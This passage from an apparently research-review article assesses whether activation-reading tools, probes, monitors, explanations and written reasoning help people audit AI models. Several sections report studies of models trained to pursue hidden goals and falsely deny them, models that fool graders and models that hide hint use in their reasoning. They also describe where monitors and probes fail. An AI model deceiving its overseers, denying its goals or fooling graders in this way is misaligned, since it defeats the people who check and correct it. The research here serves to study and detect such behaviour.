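It is fairly clear why the other tools failed. Many of their readings reflect what the task contains, rather than what drives the model's decision, which is what an auditor needs to know. In 80 of the car-buying models, the researchers measured how strongly each tool flagged each of five fields. For the logit lens, which field it was explained 47 per cent of the variation, and whether the field was part of the model's rule explained only another 2 per cent. For relevance patching, the field explained 3 per cent and being part of the rule explained another 56 per cent. A car's brand can be prominent in a model's activations because the prompt mentions a brand, whether or not the model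 uses it to decide.

Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent try to improve the auditor, running 78 experiments over about 25 hours. The agent's best version beat relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points and used no new kind of internal signal.

They argue that the test was easy, with short rules and clearly labelled fields, so the tools' poor results are a bad sign for real audits. However, the models were very small, and the auditor was given ten random cases, whereas a human auditor would choose what to ask. Better-chosen questions would probably make the outputs more informative and leave even less for the tools to add.

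### Behaviour that nobody planted

In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment on prompt edits, agents with activation-reading tools did no better than agents without them. The experiment used behaviour that models had picked up in ordinary training. Its cases came from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated process that runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator then looks for anything unexpected in the responses.

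In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script that contained a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The investigator changed only the names of the function's parameters, from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", and ran the model another 30 times. The mistake appeared in one of the new responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

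The investigator typically tries 10 to 15 such edits per case. After each edit, another model answers a fixed yes-or-no question about every new response, which shows how often the behaviour occurs before and after. Karvonen and colleagues turned the edits into claims of the form "this edit changes the frequency by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded those in between. The false claims were plausible because each came from an edit that the investigator had considered worth trying.

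A predictor agent then read the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the tool conditions, it could also query an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Karvonen and colleagues scored the estimates by AUROC, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher estimate than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three models as the predictor.

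| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. No tool helped with a second target model either. Allowing more queries didn't help, and neither did having an AI agent try to improve the prompts and settings overnight.

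The tools did influence the predictors. Opus changed between 8 and 16 per cent of its yes-or-no answers when given a tool, sometimes for good reasons. In one case, Gemma had misexplained a fragment of decompiled code. The transcript-only agent attributed the error to the surrounding decompiler output. The autoencoder's descriptions concerned only a stock explanation of the fragment, which suggested that Gemma had memorised it. With those descriptions, the agent correctly raised its estimate of the probability that the error would persist without the surrounding text from 0.25 to 0.72.

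Other readings misled the agent. When asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned famous streamers. The agent concluded that changing the default would make no difference, and it lowered its estimate for a true claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

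Karvonen and colleagues trace the lack of improvement to what the readings leave out. Each claim attributes a behaviour to one feature of the prompt, and that causal link hardly ever appeared in the tools' output. It was explicit in the autoencoder's output for three of 479 true claims. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, and on their own they separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.60. The transcript-only agent scored 0.77 on the same claims, and adding the clues to its estimates raised that by 0.001.

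When the tools' output stated no connection, Opus tended to take that as evidence that an edit would do nothing. With the autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on claims where it didn't. A human overseer who disregarded these readings would have done no worse, and might have avoided some confident mistakes.

### How far the negative result reaches

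Karvonen and colleagues raise several objections to applying this result to safety audits. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding error or an odd turn in a short story. When a model writes code to fool a grader, its activations may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which a tool might detect more easily.

The test also used questions that can be answered without an interpretability tool, since anyone who can run the model can make the edit and count the results. Companies mostly turn to interpretability for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is a proxy, but argue that some proxy is unavoidable because researchers can only score a tool where they know the answer. If a tool adds nothing on questions with simple,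 checkable causes, there is little reason to trust it on harder ones.

The strongest objection is that an auditor may only want to know whether a model represented its own conduct as concealment, which a reading could establish without explaining why the model acted. In practice, though, such findings usually also suggest a cause. For example, the finding that a model regarded a forbidden shortcut as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it regarded the shortcut as forbidden. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on tool output should count as no more than "suggestive evidence" until someone tests them by intervening on the prompt or the activations.

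Defenders of these tools also say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which auditors can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed researchers to the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included translated prompts with untranslated replies. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts, so the right hypothesis was evidently not hard to come up with. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier, and an auditor given five guesses still wouldn't know which to believe.

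Tools of this kind have done better on models that researchers deliberately trained to have a quirk. Such training often leaves an out-of-place concept in the activations, which an auditor can spot because nothing in the prompt explains it. In CHIVE, the cause was a feature of the prompt, so nothing looked out of place. Real defects could resemble either situation, and we don't know which is more common.

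CHIVE also left out attribution, the method that worked best in Pando. Attribution estimates how much each part of the input influenced the output, which is much closer to the question the predictors had to answer. All three of CHIVE's tools describe activations instead. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and similar interventions because these come close to running the experiment. The negative result therefore applies only to tools that describe activations.

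When a tool that reads activations misses a concept, the fault may lie in the tool and not in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle failed to name a concept that a simple classifier could still detect inside the oracle itself. An auditor who got no warning from such a tool would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to find.

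### Identical words from different models

Internal evidence should be most useful when two models write the same thing and only one of them is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, so that some denials were false and others true. They then applied probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The probes were trained on about 150,000 other transcripts, labelled by whether the model had said something it had reason to treat as false.

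In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. Someone reading only the visible text could not have told which model's denials were false, but the best probe distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five, just over 0.8 for two and 0.63 for one.

The probe offers the clearest gain over a bare transcript in the 2026 studies, but much of that gain comes from questioning the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the models whether they had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This measure, which uses only the model's output probabilities, had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. An auditor with access to those probabilities could have done about as well without the probe.

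The researchers kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's written reasoning, and only honest denials that it had not flagged. They then removed the reasoning and tested the probes. An auditor who could read that reasoning would already have had an excellent guide to which denials were false. The result is therefore more relevant to models whose written reasoning is hidden or uninformative, although probes might also work less well on those models.

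One model in the set pushed business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials when it spoke to business customers, but only 2 per cent when it spoke to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may effectively not have had the goal when speaking to free users. An auditor would learn as little from a probe used under the wrong conditions as from an output test that never triggers the behaviour.

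*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports another gain, from a method somewhere between questioning a model and reading its internals. The researchers gave a model a second role, called the observer, and trained it to answer questions about what the model does in its ordinary role. The observer shares the model's weights and can draw on the activations behind its behaviour. On tests for sycophancy, lying and similar faults, the observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a stronger outside model that read the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger outside models given the same training scored below 0.7, which suggests access to the model's own computation helped.

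That advantage nearly disappeared when the observer and the outside model reasoned before stating a probability, with scores of 0.823 and 0.822. The training also raised the score for direct follow-up questions from 0.776 to 0.892, close to the observer's 0.899 on the same retrained model. The study doesn't show whether the observer reports internal states or has simply learned to predict the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues compared models trained to predict themselves with models trained on the same data to predict another model, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

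In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment that isolates the contribution of the original computation. They trained monitors to judge whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original conversation. Others used activations the same model produced when it reread the conversation in a different format, after an extra instruction or in paraphrase. If the original activations held a unique trace of the model's decision, the other monitors should have done much worse.

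Monitors with the original activations scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on four models, and never beat the best alternative by more than 0.014. Most of what these monitors detected could therefore be recovered by having the model process the text of the conversation again. A person reading the transcript might not do as well, because the alternatives still used the model's own activations.

The original activations mattered more in cases where rewording the question changed the answer the model would have given without the hint. Every method did worse on these cases. A simple measure of the model's confidence in its answer, which had done well overall, had an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The monitors with the original activations kept the highest average on all four models, often by a wider margin than before. An auditor can't easily infer from the wording what a model would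 have done in such cases, because its behaviour depends on details that would seem trivial to a reader.

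## What do people rely on when explanations are shown beside a model's predictions?

Much of the research on how people use explanations of a model's predictions is older than today's language models. The main experiments, from 2020 to 2023, used models that classify images or predict prices and repayments, and none involved written reasoning. The explanations were mostly attribution maps or charts of how much each feature of a case contributed to a prediction. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for making such charts, can work by fitting a simple model to a complex model's inputs and outputs, so the charts don't always show the complex model's internal computation. They still serve the same role for the person viewing them, which is to offer reasons for an output.

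The experiment closest to an audit is in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, where Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Over 80 per cent had some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of four breeds at a time, each with the model's prediction and an attribution map. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason, either by picking one of four answers or writing their own.

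### Wrong predictions and wrong regions

The testers judged one sound model and four kinds of failure:

- a model trained on photographs with random breed labels
- a model whose final layer had random weights
- a sound model facing breeds that were not in its training data
- a model trained on photographs in which every breed had its own background, such as a highway for pugs and snow for Great Pyrenees (the testers saw it at work on photographs with those same backgrounds)

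The maps came from gradient attribution, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps for many slightly noisy copies of a photograph, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients as a blank image changes step by step into the photograph. These are the median ratings for three of the models.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
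| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A model trained on random labels gets most breeds wrong, which anyone who knows dogs can easily see. The testers rejected this model and overwhelmingly cited its predictions as the reason. They also rejected the model with the random final layer and the one given unfamiliar breeds because of wrong predictions.

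Testers were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. For every type of map, most testers said the map had not highlighted the part of the photograph they expected, so they had noticed a sign of the defect. Yet their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model.

The testers' two main cues were whether the predictions were right and whether the map highlighted the dog. When a model had been trained on random labels, its predictions were enough reason to reject it, and the maps probably added little. Adebayo and colleagues also trained a separate model with a tenth of its labels wrong. Its maps for the mislabelled images looked much like those from a model trained on correct labels, so testers could have ignored them without losing useful information.

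When the model relied on spurious backgrounds, the map was probably the best sign of the problem that the testers had. The paper doesn't state whether the predictions shown were right, but a model that relies on backgrounds should do well on photographs with the usual ones. The testers seem to have given the map too little weight.

This is an inference, because nobody fitted weights to these testers' ratings, and five models would have been too few to do so. The reasons testers gave may also differ from what swayed them. The average ratings suggest that they used the maps more than their reasons imply. With gradient maps, the average fell from 3.88 for the sound model to 2.35 for the one that relied on backgrounds, and with SmoothGrad it fell from 3.77 to 1.98. If both models' predictions were right, the predictions can't explain the drop. The maps are the obvious candidate, although the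 photographs of pugs pasted onto highways may also have lowered the ratings. With integrated gradients, however, the model that relied on backgrounds scored slightly higher than the sound one, at 3.05 against 2.81.

It seems that wrong predictions alone could lead testers to reject a model, while a map of the wrong region only made them doubtful, and only with some types of map. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be due to the task. Most people can recognise a wrong breed, but an overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right might rely more on an explanation.

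### Knowing what to look for

The 2020 experiment had no group that saw predictions without maps, so it couldn't show what the maps added. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) included such a group and also varied what people knew about the defect. The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The defective models relied on a spurious signal (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) that the researchers had added to the training images. Only some participants were warned about possible spurious signals.

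Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training images or no explanation. To calculate a concept score, researchers collect images that share a concept, such as stripes, and find the direction in the model's activations that separates them from other images. The score measures how sensitive a prediction is to changes along that direction. The influential training images are those the researchers estimated had affected a prediction most. The table gives the median ratings.

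| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both concept scores and a warning rejected the defective model. A concept score covers one named concept, so it is easy to use for someone who already suspects that concept but much less useful to anyone else. When Adebayo and colleagues compared sound and defective models on ordinary concepts only, leaving out the spurious signal, they couldn't tell the models apart.

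The explanations had some effect even without a warning. All three groups that saw them gave the defective model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from the people who saw only predictions. But the group that saw influential training images also gave the sound model a median of 3, so those images may have made people more cautious in general.

Some of that hesitation was reasonable because the maps were weak evidence. Improving the tools would help more here than improving the testers' judgment. In separate tests, the researchers found that attribution maps often highlighted a spurious tag even when the model did not rely on it. On images without the tag, the maps gave little sign that a model had learned to use it. A tester who fully trusted the maps would have rejected some sound models and passed some defective ones.

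An unsuspecting overseer can also see a valid warning and explain it away. In a 2020 study, *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people had high incomes. The researchers had planted several common problems in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. The data scientists had a tool that plotted the jump, and the researchers asked them directly how age related to income.

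Only four of the 11 data scientists expressed any doubt about what the chart showed. The others relied on the chart rather than the model's outputs, but they mistook a fault in the data for a fact about middle age. One of them said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it," and decided that it made sense. On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of six problems, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

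### Explanations with the content changed

If people use what an explanation contains, changing its content should change their verdicts. Kaur and colleagues tested this in a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. Yoo used a similar method with an AI auditor, swapping the evidence it was given.

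People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the real ones, but the two groups' ratings of whether it was ready for deployment did not measurably differ. About two-thirds of all participants thought it was ready. Most gave intuition and past experience as their reasons, and one cited good performance figures as a reason to deploy the model and see whether it worked.

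People need to understand a chart to use it properly, but at most 5.6 per cent of participants could accurately describe what the score in any of the charts meant, and around half did not understand the charts at all. People with more machine-learning experience, and people who read the charts more accurately, gave lower deployment ratings. This correlation comes from an exploratory analysis and doesn't show that training would make people more careful.

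In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 online workers to compare pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and pick the one that would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The New York model was better because the test used New York listings. Each worker saw bar charts of feature importance for ten pairs, but one group saw placebo explanations, in which the bars were random numbers.

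The other groups saw SHAP charts or charts of the weights in two simple models, ridge and lasso regression. Some workers saw models with 19 numerical features, and others saw models with eight more features, most of them categorical. The figures are the percentage of correct choices.

| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
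| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

Workers can't tell from random bars which model is better, so something else must account for the 60.2 per cent. Dinu and colleagues suggest that workers chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions told them not to. That rule would have picked the better model in five of the ten pairs with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which matches the placebo results almost exactly. They did not test this, but if they are right, workers shown random bars fell back on the models' outputs.

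The other rows show that the content of the explanations sometimes mattered. With 27 features, people shown SHAP charts were 9 points ahead of the placebo, while people shown ridge charts were 13 points behind it. Workers with ridge charts would have done better if they had ignored the charts and compared the errors, which suggests that at least some of them were using the charts. Nobody has established why SHAP helped with one set of features but hardly helped with the other.

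People who do better with an explanation may simply be looking more closely at the case or using some other cue on the screen, as may have happened with the random heatmaps in the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues.

### Overruling a correct answer

The dog-breed testers gave a suspicious map less weight than it seemed to deserve. In other experiments, people relied so heavily on explanations that they rejected correct answers.

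In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) had people inspect photographs of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars, for a single small fault. A simulated AI system first classified the chocolate as faulty or not. In half the trials where it reported a fault, a red box also marked the supposed location. The researchers ran two experiments with 30 people each and recorded participants' eye movements.

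In the second, harder experiment, a correctly placed box reduced errors from 32.7 to 1.9 per cent. When the AI system was right that there was a fault but the box marked an intact bar, errors rose from 29.3 to 54.1 per cent. People looked in the box, found nothing wrong and concluded that the chocolate was fine. They would have been right every time if they had ignored the box and accepted the system's announcement. Across all trials, the box still cut the error rate from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent, because correct boxes were much more common than misplaced ones.

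Eye-movement records show whether people who missed a fault had looked at it, which error rates can't show. When the box was misplaced, people searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds and looked at the fault in 54 per cent of trials, compared with 2.6 seconds and 75 per cent when there was no box. Most of the errors could have come from not looking. But people were wrong in 54 per cent of trials and failed to look in only 46 per cent, so in at least 7 per cent of trials they looked at the fault and still passed the chocolate.

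A red box had a lot of influence, while a map that highlighted the wrong part of a photograph had little. One likely reason is that people could check the box by looking at a single bar, and what they found there seemed to settle their question. Müller and colleagues point out that the same inference would be odd in other tasks. If a map showed that a model had identified a dog from the grass behind it, people would conclude that something was wrong with the model or the map, not that the animal wasn't a dog, and they would still have to decide how much the problem mattered. The concept scores in the 2022 experiment were also easy to apply once people had a warning, because they already had a question the scores could help them answer.

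The comparison with auditing has limits. Most participants were young adults from a university's volunteer pool, two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, and the researchers placed the boxes by hand. Participants also judged the chocolate, whereas an auditor would have to evaluate the AI system. The researchers replaced one person who had misunderstood the task and evaluated the AI.

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured the weights people give to different cues, much as a lens-model study does. They had 607 people play an investment game for real money. In each round, a player saw ten traits of a borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and decided whether to invest. The investment doubled if the borrower repaid and was lost if not. Players first made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI system's predictions, then decided on the original ten borrowers again without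 help. Some players saw only the predictions, while others also saw LIME charts of how each trait had contributed.

The researchers used regression to estimate how strongly each trait and each prediction influenced the players' decisions. Adding charts to the predictions more than tripled the weight players put on competitiveness and nearly doubled the weight on patience, the two traits the charts showed as most important. In line with the charts, it cut the weight on agreeableness, the players' own favourite, by 45 per cent. It also cut the weight on the AI's prediction by 27 per cent. Players with and without charts expected the system to be about equally accurate, so the charts evidently hadn't made them lose faith in it.

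Players with charts did worse as a result, making the more profitable choice 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent for players who saw only the predictions. The difference came largely from highly competitive borrowers whom the AI system expected to repay. Players with charts refused to invest in 46.5 per cent of these cases, compared with 21.2 per cent for the others. The prediction already reflected competitiveness, so these players in effect counted it twice. The prediction and its explanation contained much of the same information, like overlapping cues in a lens-model study.

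After the AI system was removed, players kept giving more weight to competitiveness and patience, which they had already believed mattered in the direction the charts showed. But they returned to their old weight on agreeableness, which the charts had contradicted.

Bauer and colleagues found a similar asymmetry among 153 property professionals who estimated the prices of German flats. The experts estimated how much features such as a balcony added to the price, both before and after working with an AI system. Those who saw SHAP values changed these estimates by an average of €299 per square metre, compared with €165 for those who saw only predictions. The SHAP values had about 50 per cent more influence when they agreed with an expert's view of whether a feature raised or lowered the price. When experts had little confidence in their view, agreement made no difference.

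An auditor who firmly believes a model is safe may likewise accept a reassuring reading more readily than a worrying one. This is an extrapolation, because Bauer and colleagues' participants used explanations to learn about borrowers and flats, and none had to decide whether the AI system was defective. The fitted weights in the investment game are also averages over many players, who may have differed a great deal.

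### Confidence as a competing cue

Many systems display a confidence score next to each prediction. This score usually comes from the model's output probabilities, so it is output evidence. A single number is also much easier to use than a chart with ten bars.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, analysed data from two earlier experiments in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications with advice from an AI system. Everyone saw the system's recommendation, its confidence and one of two types of explanation. Local explanations showed how features contributed to the recommendation in that case, while model-centric explanations summarised the system's general behaviour, for instance as rules.

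In the 1,066 decisions where the system was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct human decision by 2.8. A local explanation multiplied them by about 1.5 compared with a model-centric one. The regression coefficients imply the following rates of correct decisions.

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric explanation | 49% | 73% |
| Local explanation | 59% | 81% |

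This agrees with earlier signs that people are drawn to a simple performance figure, such as the error on an Airbnb listing. The type of explanation also affected decisions, so the result does not support the stronger view that explanations make no difference. The analysis left out anyone who hadn't seen an explanation, so it can't be used to compare either type with no explanation.

It is harder to say whether people were right to rely on confidence. A well-calibrated system is right more often when it is more confident, so its confidence scores are normally informative. But the experimenters had balanced the cases so that confidence didn't indicate whether the advice was right. In the loan task, for example, high-confidence recommendations were wrong as often as low-confidence ones. Participants who expected confidence to work as it normally does were being sensible, but the design made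 them look gullible. Brunswik's principle of representative design is meant to prevent this sort of mismatch between an experiment and normal conditions.

The analysis also overstates how useful confidence is as a guide. The figures above come from cases where the advice was right, the only cases in which following confident advice can help. Cau and Spano looked separately at cases where the system was wrong and had low confidence, but not at cases where it was wrong and had high confidence. Following confident advice would do the most damage in those cases. The odds of 2.8 therefore measure how much people used the cue, not how much it helped them.

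When the system was wrong and had low confidence, local explanations seemed to make people less likely to copy the error if they scored low on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thought, and more likely to copy it if they scored high. If this effect is real, it would be a problem for AI oversight, which presumably attracts people who enjoy effortful thought. But the finding is based on 133 decisions and only just reaches statistical significance, and the reported percentages are hard to reconcile with the regression coefficients.

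## Do people use a language model's written reasoning to check its answers?

A language model's written reasoning is output evidence, but people read it to learn how the model reached its answer, as they would with an attribution map. It is also far easier to read than an attribution map or a list of features. Experiments with written reasoning therefore show how well people use apparent evidence of a model's process when it is in plain English.

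Overseers can check the steps of a model's written reasoning for mistakes, or they can treat the reasoning as a record of what caused the answer. An arithmetic mistake in the text is a mistake whatever the model computed internally, so only the second use requires the text to reflect that computation faithfully.

A model's written reasoning influences its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three models. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the models' answers, but the models generally didn't acknowledge this.

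Text can also influence an answer without being a valid argument for it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models trained on school-level maths problems whose reasoning a program can check exactly. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of correct answers came with invalid reasoning, even though the models were trained only on valid reasoning. The researchers trained other models on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems. These models still answered 82 per cent of problems like those in their training correctly, but their written reasoning was never valid. In models like these, a flaw in the written reasoning is weaker evidence of a wrong answer than it would be in a pupil's homework.

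### Picking the sentence that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. They used reasoning that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 easy maths problems. To find out what influenced a sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else and had the model write the later sentence again. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random variation couldn't explain any change. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences out of 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a real change and ratings of 8 or more as no change.

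Eighty university graduates answered 50 questions each. Each question asked them to pick which of four earlier sentences changed a later sentence when it was deleted, and showed them how the changed version began. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 per cent. Neither a technical background nor more time on a question made a measurable difference.

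On half the questions, at least half the participants picked the same sentence, so they weren't simply guessing. But that choice was right only 40 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9 per cent on Qwen's, which is below chance. Participants seem to have shared a mistaken idea of how the models' reasoning text worked.

In one question, a model calculated Charleston's number of sheep by multiplying Seattle's 20 by four. Most people chose an earlier sentence stating that Charleston had four times as many sheep as Seattle, but deleting it made no difference, probably because the model had repeated the fact just before the calculation. In another question, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," which most readers would dismiss as filler.

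These examples also show that the test is limited, because it measures whether the next sentence changes, not whether the final answer does. Removing a filler phrase may only change the order in which the model does the same steps. People might be better at identifying the steps an answer depends on. But an auditor who reads a transcript and concludes that a model acted because of something it wrote earlier is making the kind of inference that people got wrong in this test.

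### Finding a planted mistake

People judge a model's answers much better when they check its written reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 participants recruited in university classes judged solutions in six formats. GPT-5 either answered directly, reasoned step by step, took a majority vote over five chains of reasoning, made a plan and carried it out, split the problem into subquestions, or applied a general template.

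The problems came from three benchmarks, covering arithmetic, logic, and factual questions that require combining several facts. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted one error in each of 42 solutions. Each participant checked a mix of correct and faulty solutions to one problem for errors, and rated whether they would rely on solutions to another, from 1 (would not) to 5 (would). At the end, participants voted for the most helpful format, though five saw no difference.

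| Format | Errors detected | Errors located | False alarms | Reliance | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96.2% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 | 3 |
| Step by step | 91.7% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 | 11 |
| Majority vote | 93.5% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 | 0 |
| Plan first | 95.8% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 | 13 |
| Subquestions | 92.3% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 | 11 |
| Template | 96.3% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 | 7 |

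Detection was high in every format, partly because the researchers counted "I cannot determine" as detecting an error. The formats differed more in how often people found the faulty step. The "located" column covers only cases where people named a step. Across all faulty solutions, people found the planted error in 88 per cent of those written step by step, 73 per cent of those with subquestions and 50 per cent of those with a plan.

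The format with a plan got the most votes and the second-highest reliance rating, although people often misidentified which of its steps was wrong. This is the clearest case of people preferring an explanation that they struggled to use for verification. Across all the formats, the contrast between preference and usefulness for verification is weaker than Lim and colleagues suggest, because step-by-step reasoning received only two fewer votes than the plan, and subquestions were both popular and good for locating errors.

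Participants also chose subquestions most often as the format that helped them evaluate a solution critically, but it had the highest rate of false alarms. There were false alarms on five of 24 sound solutions in that format and two of 26 with step-by-step reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance. Average answers leaned towards verifying in every format, contrary to Lim and colleagues' warning that people trusted the popular formats without wanting to verify them.

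The formats differed in wording and length as well as structure, because each came from a different prompt. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, reduced this problem by putting the same underlying explanations into four layouts, one in plain text and three interactive. They gave each of 125 students ten solutions to school maths problems in one of these layouts. The interactive layouts kept the question in view and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. Students located 66.1 per cent of errors in plain text, 79.3 per cent in interactive text, 80.1 per cent in a code-like layout and 85.2 per cent in a diagram.

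This is the strongest positive result among the recent experiments. The students also judged more solutions correctly with the interactive layouts (80.6 to 85.6 per cent) than with plain text (73.5 per cent). This is weaker evidence, because nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who always answered "incorrect" would have scored 90 per cent, more than any group. Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and response time, which is almost certainly a reporting mistake. In their separate comparisons with plain text, the interactive layouts still did better on accuracy and error location.

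Real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that a model without training in extended reasoning often gave a wrong answer at the end that its earlier steps had not led to. Someone who checked the steps carefully but skimmed the conclusion could miss the mistake.

It is also unclear how often people read the reasoning when nobody asks them to. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine participants said they reviewed it sometimes or often, but the researchers had deliberately recruited experienced users of reasoning models.

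### When people can't redo the work

Unlike undergraduates given school maths problems, overseers often have to judge answers they couldn't have produced. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated that situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using science and maths questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished secondary school, so most could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Five groups of 25 people took part. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements.

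| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. This is more favourable to written reasoning than the researchers' conclusion that it persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. But each acceptance rate rests on only about 100 judgements, so neither the improvement nor the apparent advantage of seeing both sides is well established.

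People also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful most often (83 per cent of cases), although a different model had written it after the AI answered, and the full reasoning least often (56.5 per cent). A company that chose explanations by user ratings would therefore have picked the one-sided argument, which led people to accept the most wrong answers.

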